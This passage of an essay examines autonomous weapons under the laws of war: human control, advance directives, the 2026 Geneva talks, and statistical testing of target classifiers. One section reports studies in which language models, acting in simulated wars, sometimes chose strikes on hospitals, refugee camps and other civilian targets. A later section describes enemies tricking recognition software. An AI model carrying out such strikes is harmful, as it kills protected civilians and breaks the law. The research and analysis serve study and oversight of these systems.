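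Soldiers misjudge too, and Schieman suggests that the difficulty of the law may partly explain why they so often fall short of what governments expect of them. Pointing to soldiers' mistakes is a fair answer to anyone who would reject a machine for making any mistakes, and it makes the comparison between machines and soldiers a matter of evidence. It doesn't address the objection of Kalpouzos, who opposes handing over the judgement however well the machine performs.

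### A ship at sea and a patrol in a town

How far these replies succeed depends on the mission. One example is a warship's close-in gun in automatic mode, firing at missiles that are seconds away. A missile is a military objective by its nature, so nobody has to work out what its owner is using it for, and it carries no crew who could surrender. If no other vessel is near, H is zero, so H > kA is false for all positive k and A, and nobody needs to know their values. The captain makes the important judgement when she decides that the sea and sky around her are clear enough to switch the gun to automatic. The remaining decisions can follow a few rules about speed, range and direction, and the gun can hold fire on doubtful targets with little disadvantage if the crew can still fire by hand.

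According to the ICRC, most present uses of autonomous weapons resemble this one. Armed forces generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. An operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them. Mines are the main exception, and they have done severe harm to civilians.

A robot on patrol in a town has none of these advantages. The people it meets may be fighters, policemen or shopkeepers with guns, and a house is a military objective only if someone is using it, or intends to use it, for a military purpose. Civilians are always close, so H is rarely zero and the value of k matters in nearly every attack. Conditions can change from one street to the next, long after anyone last reviewed the settings. Defeasible rules would keep the robot consistent, but it would still depend on other people's guesses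 about what is reasonable and excessive there, and it would hardly ever fire if it refused every unclear case.

Many missions lie between the two. Attacking a column of tanks in an empty desert is close to attacking the ship, although the crews can surrender. So is the Harpy's search for radars, provided none of the radars is on a school. Wood (2025) argues that the principle of distinction governs how people use weapons rather than the weapons themselves, and so can't support a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons. The arguments from the nature of law fit that conclusion better than a general ban does. They are strongest against sending such weapons into towns, and the ICRC reports that armed forces are already seeking to use them against more kinds of targets and in more situations.

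## Ways to divide the decision between people and machines

If the laws of war call for judgement that no rulebook contains, a person has to supply it, which could happen before launch, during the attack or both. Some writers would let a machine work alone within limits that people set. Others would let it advise or veto, but never choose. One philosophical definition of "meaningful human control" depends less on when a person steps in than on what the weapon responds to. Another proposal would have commanders write down beforehand what the machine may do. The strictest critics think that no machine should make a lethal decision.

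### A munition that searches for artillery

Suppose enemy howitzers are shelling a brigade from somewhere in a 10 km by 10 km square of countryside. The square contains woods, fields and two villages that most people have left. A captain on the brigade's staff has a small aircraft with a warhead, a camera and software trained to recognise howitzers, but no radio link. The aircraft is programmed to search the square for up to two hours, attack the first howitzer it recognises, and crash in a field if it finds none. It flies at 100 km an hour and its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, so it can search 50 square km an hour and needs the full two hours to cover the square once.

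The captain checks that morning's aerial photographs and launches the aircraft at 2:00 p.m. At 3:40 it finds a howitzer in a farmyard. The farmhouse was empty in the photographs, but a family has since returned. The aircraft dives and destroys the howitzer, and the explosion kills two of the family. Who chose the howitzer as the target, who could have stopped the attack, and who is accountable for the two deaths?

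### A tool within limits

People who regard the aircraft as a tool compare it with a shell, which nobody can call back either. The law judges gunners by what they could have expected when they fired. On this view, the captain made the important decision when she chose to attack howitzers, in that square, between two and four o'clock. Government experts meeting at the UN concluded that states should set similar limits on the types of target such weapons can engage and on the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

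How much the limits achieve depends on the machine. In his essays for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, Lambert distinguishes controlled, supervised, autonomous and "innovative" machines. The captain's aircraft would be controlled if she flew it by radio and aimed the dive herself. It would be supervised if it flew and searched by itself while she watched the video and could take over. Without a radio link, it is autonomous and follows a fixed program inside the area she chose. It would be innovative if it learned during the flight that lorries often stop beside howitzers, and began to attack lorries as well. It might still keep to her limits on area and time, but it would be attacking targets she had not chosen.

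The captain chose a type of target, a place and a time, and the software chose which gun to attack. Nobody could stop the attack after launch. The captain is responsible for the limits she set, so an investigator would ask whether it was reasonable to send the aircraft over two villages based on photographs several hours old. If it was, the deaths may be a lawful accident, as they may be when a family drives into the path of a shell.

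The comparison with a shell is weakest on time. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, but during a two-hour search a family can walk from one side of the square to the other. Tighter limits would remove much of the difference. If a radar that tracks shells back to their guns narrows the search to a square 2 km on each side, the aircraft can cover it in less than five minutes, and the captain can have someone check the whole area just before launch. But she can do this only if she already knows roughly where the guns are. The long search is most useful when she doesn't, and then she probably also knows little about who else is there.

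### An adviser or a check

A machine can also help without choosing the target. Suppose the aircraft does have a radio link. It sends the captain a picture of the howitzer, warns her of a house 30 metres away with a car outside, and circles until she replies. She chooses the target, can stop the attack, and is responsible for it.

The software could also have a veto. The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have argued for this approach, which they call "minimally-just AI". Their weapon would not strike people or objects it recognised as protected, such as a hospital marked with a red cross, even if a soldier had aimed at them. The software could block an attack but not start one. Arkin's governor also has a veto, but it checks attacks generated by the robot's own software, so nobody needs to choose the individual target.

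A mistaken veto spares the people at the target but can endanger others. If the software takes a camouflage net for a medical tent and refuses to fire, the howitzer under the net will go on shelling the brigade. The designers therefore have to decide whether the captain may override a refusal. Engineers study such problems under the name "authority sharing". For example, some American F-16 fighters have a system that takes over the controls when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

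In Toulouse, Catherine Tessier, Frédéric Dehais and colleagues treat functions that an operator and a robot share, such as steering, as resources that both may try to use at once. In one of their scenarios, a ground robot with a failing battery starts to return home while its operator is still trying to identify a target. An operator who has missed the battery warning may think the robot has malfunctioned and fight it for control. Shared control therefore requires both a decision about who has the final say and a way to make sure the operator knows when and why the machine has taken over.

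The captain's aircraft could face a similar conflict. Suppose its fuel is running low and she has not replied because the enemy has jammed the radio. If the aircraft abandons the attack, the arrangement still works as intended, but the aircraft is lost and the gun survives. If it attacks without an answer, it becomes an autonomous weapon whenever the link fails, which may be most of the time near a modern front line. Even with a good link, a captain who receives forty pictures an hour may approve them all without looking properly, so she can have formal authority without really deciding.

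### Tracking and tracing

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, but left open what would make control meaningful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people control what they do if their action comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to whole systems of people, machines and procedures, and set two conditions:

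- **Tracking:** the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold him or her responsible for those effects.

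Tracking depends on what the system would do if the situation were different. It isn't enough for the aircraft to hit a howitzer that the captain wanted to destroy. It must also hold back when there is a good reason not to attack. Several such reasons could arise during the two-hour search:

| What happens after launch | What the relevant reasons call for | Would the aircraft respond? |
|---|---|---|
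| A family returns to the farmhouse | Wait, or look for another gun | Only if it can detect people, or if it avoids all houses |
| The gun's crew surrenders | Spare the crew | Only if it can recognise a surrender |
| The brigade's own infantry captures the gun | Leave the gun alone | No, because the gun looks the same |
| A ceasefire begins at three o'clock | Stop the search | No, because nobody can contact it |

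The captain could improve this without watching the attack. A rule against attacking near buildings would protect the family, and a radio link would let someone call off the search when the ceasefire began. But putting a person in the loop does not guarantee tracking. If the captain approved every picture after a one-second glance, the attack would go ahead whether or not a family car was in the yard.

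Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. Suppose the captain believes that the software can detect civilians, although its engineers trained it only on military vehicles. The engineers know this, but they don't know that anyone will send the aircraft over a village. Together, they and the captain know enough to foresee what may happen at the farm, but no one person does. Better training for the captain would solve the problem. Without it, there could be a responsibility gap, meaning that it would be unfair to blame anyone for the deaths.

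When the system meets both conditions, it makes sense to say that people chose the gun even though software picked it out, because the attack depended on their reasons. The captain, a colleague with a radio or a rule in the software could stop the attack. The people who satisfy the tracing condition are responsible for the result. The aircraft that killed the family did not meet the tracking condition, so on this account nobody should have launched it over that square.

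The definition doesn't settle which reasons should prevail when they conflict. The captain wants to stop the shelling, her government may want to hold the province, and the law gives her reasons to protect the family. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later ranked reasons by how close they are to the action, from immediate intentions to general plans and values, but somebody still has to decide which should prevail. The definition also sets no standard of reliability. A weapon that holds back for 95 families out of 100 tracks reasons better than one that holds back for 50, but it isn't clear that either is good enough.

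### Deciding in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) calls the word "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous, and asks what would make a commander responsible for a machine that acts beyond the commander's reach. Her main concern is time. Some machines react faster than people can think. Others, such as a surveillance vessel crossing an ocean, do so little for so long that nobody can stay attentive. A swarm may do too many things at once for anyone to follow.

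Devitt's solution is to do the thinking beforehand, at a human pace. A commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers, slowing down the fast systems and speeding up the slow ones. The commander would then sign an "advance control directive", which sets out what the machine may do while nobody can intervene. She takes the idea from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide.

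The directive would describe the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can operate in, and the missions the commander authorises. It would also cover the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the division of responsibility between the commander and the manufacturer. It would include safety procedures, plans for recovering a damaged machine, and requirements for records that investigators can examine later.

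Signing off on a decision makes a commander responsible only if, as in medicine, the person signing is free to refuse, well informed and capable of understanding the choice. Devitt argues that a commander given only facts selected to suit somebody else's agenda is not free enough to bear moral responsibility. She calls soldiers "cooked apples" if they take the blame for a complex system in which they had no real control, as distinct from "bad apples", who knowingly do wrong.

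For the artillery mission, the captain and her advisers might fly the aircraft over a digital copy of the square many times, sometimes with people back in the farmhouses, and then forbid attacks within 150 metres of any building. The aircraft would then leave the gun in the farmyard alone, and the family would survive even though nobody knew they were there. If it attacked a gun in an open field, the captain would have chosen the conditions for that attack but not the gun. Nobody could stop the aircraft after launch, and she would answer for the directive. Devitt suggests that her superiors should also have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for using the aircraft.

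In flight, this aircraft is still a tool working within limits. Devitt adds a standard for how people set those limits. A captain who draws a square on a map in ten seconds has set limits without thinking about what might happen inside them.

Devitt acknowledges weaknesses in her model. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to prepare for what happens. She also quotes the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who warned that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a narrow set of functions, and that the machine will not revise the agreement.

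That reply isn't enough for the farmhouse. When a patient's directive doesn't fit what has happened, a doctor or relative at the bedside can notice and interpret it. The aircraft has nobody to do this, and it can't depart from the directive, which is dangerous if the directive is wrong. The cases also differ morally because patients decide about their own bodies, while the captain decides about other people's lives. Devitt considers the related objection that commanders don't put themselves at risk when they sign. She answers that they risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something terrible. Those risks may make the captain careful, but the family still has no say in the decision.

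Devitt argues only that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, there should be a directive that explains why. She doesn't endorse any particular weapon. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

### No delegation of lethal decisions

The strictest critics would reject the captain's aircraft unless a person chose the howitzer, however carefully she prepared the mission. Devitt opens her chapter with a passage from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who requires the people who verify targets and start an attack to have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and to be accountable for what they do. A person could meet these requirements with an aircraft that only sends pictures and waits. Asaro objects to letting an automated process take over the decision to kill.

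On this view, the captain would have done wrong at two o'clock, when she launched a weapon that would select its own target. She and whoever gave her the order would be responsible for that even if the aircraft found nothing and crashed in a field. This makes responsibility much easier to assign, because an investigator need not work out why the software attacked that gun. But it also means the brigade may have to endure the shelling whenever jamming keeps people from choosing the targets. Critics who oppose delegation on principle accept that consequence, however accurate the aircraft is.

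The International Committee of the Red Cross uses similar language but seeks a narrower ban. In ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), it insists that life-and-death decisions must never be left to machines. Its director for international law, Cordula Droege, does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. According to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), she wants a treaty to set absolute prohibitions, above all on machines targeting people.

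A ban on weapons that target people would not cover the captain's aircraft, because a howitzer is an object. An attack would probably still kill the crew standing around the gun. The distinction between people and objects has a practical basis, though, because a howitzer is always military equipment, while a camera often can't show whether a person is a fighter. The farmhouse shows that a ban on targeting people would still have to be combined with limits on where and when such weapons may attack objects.

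### How official texts describe the human role

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the phrase does not require anyone to control the weapon after launch. The captain's decision at two o'clock might therefore meet this requirement, if she understood the aircraft and had good reason to think the square was nearly empty.

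Australia describes control as something many people exercise at different stages. Devitt summarises a 2019 government document in which control starts with law, policy and design, continues through testing and training, and ends with the decision to use the weapon under particular rules of engagement. This is a realistic picture of how armed forces work, but it spreads the decision over so many people that each may assume someone else has considered the farmhouse.

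In 2021 the French defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, meaning machines that can change their own operating rules and act without any assessment of the situation by military command. It was willing to accept "partially autonomous" weapons, which may identify and attack targets by themselves within a framework that commanders set and control. The captain's aircraft follows fixed rules, and she assessed the situation before launch, so the committee would probably call it partially autonomous, while the Pentagon would call it autonomous. The French distinction resembles Lambert's between autonomous and innovative machines. A government that adopts it can renounce fully autonomous weapons and still buy the captain's aircraft.

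The Red Cross wants people to stay involved for longer. Devitt describes its 2021 position as calling for effective human supervision, so that people can intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. An American lawyer might ask whether the captain judged well at two o'clock, but the Red Cross would also ask whether she could still have called the aircraft back at twenty to four.

### The elements of September 2026

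The closest thing to an agreed international wording is a set of "elements" for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, drafted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the convention as a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts working under the convention adopted the elements officially on 4 September 2026, though the talks ran into the early hours of the next day. The text is not binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports.

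The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained its working description of these weapons shortly before the group adopted it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. Like the Pentagon's directive, it distinguishes between a system sent against a particular formation that people have identified and one that picks its own targets within a category. It covers the captain's aircraft because she told it to look for howitzers in general. It would not cover the aircraft if a scout had found a battery of six guns and she had sent it against those six.

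The wording on the human role changed during the negotiations. In March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes the chair moving this requirement from the part of the draft on existing humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. That would have made it easier to read as a new obligation. By September, the chair and the Turkish delegate were speaking of "control and human judgment". Taken literally, this phrase requires only the judgment to be human, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the adopted text as requiring human control as well.

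In the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate denies that the references to control and human judgment create legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law, or that they require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also understands one paragraph to allow autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Supporters of limits or advance directives could accept that reading, but it would be much harder to reconcile with the Red Cross's demand for timely intervention. The United States also wanted flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters.

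Human Rights Watch complains that Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. Dropping design and development matters for tracing, because engineers are often the people who best understand what a weapon can do.

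Part of the idea remains in the elements. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week later, In den Bosch explains that the elements require people to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. They also include measures on responsibility and accountability. A state that took seriously the requirement that people understand the weapon could not give the captain an aircraft whose limitations only its engineers knew.

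### What the Geneva conference decided

The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Early on 21 November, they agreed to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons within two years, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. According to Anews, a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

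Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, and Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though its forces rely heavily on drones that steer themselves in the final seconds of an attack.

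At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and suggested that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, according to the United Nations transcript. He accepted that human control is important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to choose its own methods. That would let one army treat the captain's ten-second square on a map as control, while another required a radio link and a person watching the video.

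Britain and China wanted the next mandate to be based on consensus. Austria warned that more discussion without a clear aim would not resolve the remaining disagreements, and called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a treaty, negotiated within one year, that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

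The Red Cross wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. It regretted the missed opportunity and noted, in a statement quoted by Anews, that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish one by the end of 2026.

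Under the convention's consensus rule, any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Reuters, and negotiators spent much of the last night arguing over a few words. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. Supporters of a treaty could then write one without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

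## Whether lawful results would be enough

Suppose that engineers train a weapon on thousands of examples, without writing any legal rules into its software, until it attacks only lawful targets, never causes excessive harm to civilians and spares everyone who surrenders. If lawful conduct is enough, an army only has to find out whether the weapon behaves this way, and no longer has to translate words like "reasonable" and "excessive" into code.

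### Complying with a rule and following it

Schieman's three difficulties all concern explicit rules. He admits that he may have read Arkin too literally, since commanders may only want machines that act in accordance with the law, whether or not they follow rules. He accepts that if engineers could build such machines, all sides in a war might be considerably better off than they are with soldiers.

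Schieman's reply draws on the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account of rule-following, in which an agent follows a rule only if it accepts the rule and acts in line with it, and the acceptance explains the act and makes it rational. When Schieman types at his desk with his shoes on, he complies with a possible rule that requires shoes at the computer, but he isn't following it, because it has no influence on what he does. Similarly, a weapon whose conduct merely matches the law would comply with the law without following it. Schieman adds that criminal courts care about a defendant's intent as well as the act.

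Complying with a rule is different from following it, but the difference may not matter to the people in front of the weapon. A family is equally safe whether a weapon spares them because of a rule or because of its training, as long as it would spare them again tomorrow. Intent matters to courts largely because they have to decide whom to punish, which is a separate question. Boghossian's conditions are also hard for Arkin's governor to meet. The governor contains a ban on attacking cultural property, and the ban explains why it blocks an attack, but it doesn't accept the ban as a soldier might. If acceptance requires understanding, neither the governor nor a trained network meets the conditions. But a trained network might meet them if acceptance only requires that something inside the machine represents the rule and causes the behaviour.

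Schieman's other, stronger point is that a machine trained on lawful attacks would not learn that targeting civilians is always illegal. At best, he writes, it would learn "something closely resembling that law", and nobody could be sure from inspecting the network where the two differ. If the civilians in the training images are all on foot or in cars, the network might learn to spare people who are walking or driving. That rule would give the right answer for every training image but could fail to spare a farmer on a tractor. To find out whether a lawful record is enough, someone has to show how the weapon will behave in cases that nobody has tried.

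### Howard's defence of machines that learn

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (2023), by the philosopher Don Howard, takes a more hopeful view of training. Howard accepts Arkin's standard, that a system should perform better than the average soldier, but thinks no list of rules can cover every contingency on a battlefield. He would keep Arkin's rules and add neural networks that acquire moral habits from experience, much as children do when adults raise them.

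Arkin objects that such a network is a black box, which cannot justify its choices and whose operator cannot reliably predict them. Howard replies that people are also somewhat unpredictable and that they rationalise their moral choices after the fact. He sees no reason to demand more of robots, and expects explainable AI research to produce similar rationalisations for them. His reply is fair to anyone who believes that soldiers always know why they acted, but an investigator could not learn from a rationalisation whether the weapon spared a girl because she was a child or because she was standing in shadow. Only the true reason would help to predict whether it will spare a child in sunlight.

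In October 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard argues that an autonomous drone on Arkin's model, carrying a list of protected coordinates, would not have fired at it. He is probably right, if somebody had loaded the correct coordinates. But the same list could block the weapons of a crewed aircraft, so the example supports giving software a veto more than letting it choose targets. The example also depends on a coded rule, so it does not support relying on learned habits.

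Howard would check results through Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Government experts would specify what each type of weapon must be able to do. Britain's Brimstone missile, in its autonomous mode, would need to tell battle tanks from passenger vehicles within a set area, while a robot guarding a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions. Since states won't show each other their software, they would demonstrate the weapon's performance in realistic scenarios. They might then file a certificate with a body such as the UN or the Red Cross.

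Howard mentions worries that some reviews are perfunctory, that few states have certified that they carry out reviews regularly, and that a government can avoid a review by calling a new weapon a modification of an old one. But he takes too much comfort from demonstrations, such as the videos arms makers like to show of their products doing impressive things, because a maker who picks the scenarios will pick ones the weapon handles well.

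### Tests of language models

Schieman calls trained networks notoriously brittle. He writes that they cope with cases that resemble their training data but struggle with new tasks and even small changes of context. He was writing when ChatGPT was new, and language models have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks. Researchers have also begun to test them on the laws of war. Language models differ from the software that recognises vehicles in a drone's camera image, but they learned about the law from examples, so the tests give some idea of how closely the results of such training match the law.

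AI models usually refuse requests that are openly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused over 98%.

GPT-4o did much worse when nobody asked it to break the law. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war among six imaginary countries, 30 for each of three models. In each simulation, one model played all six countries. On each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, including five on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Google's Gemini-2.5 struck at least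 one of these targets in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. The menu named the targets, so the models can't have mistaken them for military ones.

LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4% of the maximum of 252 choices. Even this low rate produced an unlawful strike in most of its simulations. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the crisis went on. The expected casualties from an average strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a shorter test would have made the models look safer. Drinkall warns that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression.

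Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, based 136 scenarios on conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries and places. In early 2026 they asked nine models to recommend a course of action in each. Experts in military law wrote checklists, and three AI models used these to judge whether the recommendations were lawful. Five of the nine models could also reason at length before answering, which improved their scores a little:

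| Model | Legal constraints respected | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% |

Most of the models' violations occurred when they failed to identify which rule applied. Li and colleagues think reasoning helped because it led the models to write out the legal constraints first. The models complied more often when they wrote out the law, which gives Schieman some support. But the written reasoning did not always change the final choice, so it isn't clear that the models were following the rules they had written out.

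Small models, the kind a drone's computer could run, did far worse. Llama-3.2-3B, running on a laptop, satisfied 31.0% of the constraints. After Li and colleagues compressed it to save memory, it satisfied only 7.5% and still took about 17 seconds per decision.

### What the scores leave out

None of these figures is an error rate for a weapon. The scenarios describe the situation in words, so a model never has to work out from a blurred image whether a building is a hospital. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the three judges individually agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time, so part of the gap between the best models and a perfect score may come from the judges' mistakes. All three judges were also among the nine models tested.

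Recognising objects in images brings further problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose image classifier on military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on the first, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The researchers, who work at the Dutch institute TNO, were studying how to find a classifier's systematic errors and did not try to build the best one. The differences still matter, because a buyer who had seen only the first and third results would have expected more than 80% on the second. Schieman's remark about small changes of context now seems truer of cameras than of text.

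### Better than which soldiers?

Neither Drinkall nor Li and colleagues tested soldiers on the same scenarios as the models, so their results cannot show whether any model meets Arkin's standard. A fair comparison would give soldiers and machines the same scenes, information and orders. It would count attacks on people the law protects. It would also count failures to stop fighters who then kill someone, because otherwise a machine could outscore the soldiers by never firing.

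Somebody would also need to know who the people in each scene were, which investigators often can't establish after a real strike. Their identities would be known in an exercise with actors. But Arkin's case depends on soldiers being frightened, angry or grieving, and soldiers in an exercise are none of these, so the exercise would probably make them look better than they are in war.

The choice of soldiers for the comparison matters. Howard speaks of the average soldier, but an army that could give the same task to an experienced drone crew should compare the machine with that crew. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, rejects direct comparisons between machines and people. It recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, because an autonomous weapon's performance depends on those who maintain,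 arm and deploy it.

A lower error rate can also go with more deaths if the number of attacks rises. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and wrongly hit civilians in two. Machines with half that error rate are cheap, so the army uses them for 1,000 attacks, and they wrongly hit civilians in ten. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) makes the related point that a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than any single soldier.

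### A classifier that is right 99% of the time

Consider a robot in a town of 1,000 people, 50 of whom are combatants. Its classifier gives the right answer for 99% of the combatants and for 99% of the civilians. On average, it will sort them like this:

| | Combatants | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People in the town | 50 | 950 |
| Classified as combatants | 49.5 | 9.5 |
| Classified as civilians | 0.5 | 940.5 |

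The classifier picks out about 59 people as combatants, and about 9.5 of them, or 16%, are civilians. There are so many more civilians than combatants that even a 1% error rate produces a substantial number of mistakes. If a is the classifier's accuracy for each group and p is the proportion of combatants in the population, the proportion of civilians among those it picks out is

(1 − a)(1 − p) / [(1 − a)(1 − p) + ap]

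This comes to 1% in a camp where half the people are combatants and 67% in a town where only 5 in 1,000 are, although the classifier is equally accurate in all three places.

In the first town, a person whom the classifier picks out has an 84% chance of being a combatant, so Arkin's governor, with its threshold τ set at 0.95, ought to hold fire. But the robot can calculate the 84% only if it has a rough estimate of how many combatants are in the town, and armies fighting insurgents seldom have one. For only 1% of the people picked out there to be civilians, the classifier could mistake only about one civilian in 1,900 for a combatant.

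### Three thousand trials without a mistake

Proving that a classifier is nearly that good takes a lot of testing. Take the slightly easier goal of showing that it mistakes fewer than one civilian in 1,000. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error would be

0.999<sup>n</sup>

For n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if the classifier makes no mistakes in 3,000 trials, the army can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it makes one mistake, the army needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error. By the same reasoning, a language model that made no mistakes in 136 independent scenarios might still make mistakes in about 2% of similar cases.

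The trials have to be independent. Three thousand frames of one farmer crossing a field amount to little more than one trial. Alblas and colleagues had 289 images from Ukraine, but from only three videos, and whatever made the second video difficult probably affected many of its images. The trials also have to take place in the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Success in the countryside in summer is weak evidence that the weapon will work in a town in the snow, so the army may need a separate series of trials for each kind of place, and another whenever engineers retrain the software.

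### What reliability the duty of distinction demands

The laws of war set no maximum error rate. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I forbids indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A weapon that picked targets almost at random would clearly fall under this ban, but the wording doesn't settle whether one mistake in 100 is too many.

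According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a weapon's reliability can be judged only for a particular task, place and user. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and a marine who keeps the sand out will get better results than a novice. If an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radio signals much as the Harpy does, destroys a civilian transmitter, it has worked as designed, and the fault lies with the people who fired it where civilians were transmitting.

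On this view, distinction requires attackers to have good grounds for expecting that a particular weapon will attack only lawful targets in the place where they use it. This reading is sensible, and it explains why no single percentage could suit every mission. It also means that an officer who sends a robot into a town would need results from trials in similar towns, with a similar mixture of fighters and civilians.

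Leveringhaus doubts that such evidence will be available. He considers autonomous weapons so unpredictable that using them would be reckless in most places where states have fought in the past 25 years, although very remote areas might be an exception. He worries, for example, that a robot that learns from experience might come to treat all children as threats after one child throws a stone at it.

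### An enemy who chooses the cases

Statistical testing assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones, and an enemy has good reason to make them differ. Fighters who discover that the software looks for rifles will hide their rifles. A force that wanted to provoke an atrocity could look for a paint pattern that makes the software misclassify a bus as a troop carrier, and paint it on every bus in the district. A mistake that occurred once in 3,000 trials, or never, could then occur every day, because its frequency would depend on the enemy's choices.

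Li and colleagues found something similar when they replaced 40% of the tactical information in their scenarios with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The best model's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48, but only to 0.74 when the same proportion of the information was missing. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. These scores measure tactics, not compliance with the law, but a weapon that relies on the wrong report about a building may attack the people inside.

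Soldiers fall for tricks too, but they can warn one another by radio, whereas weapons running the same software make the same mistakes. An army should probably pay people to try to deceive the weapon during its trials. This would reveal weaknesses but not produce a trustworthy error rate, because nobody knows which tricks a real enemy will think of.

### Dignity and the machine's choice

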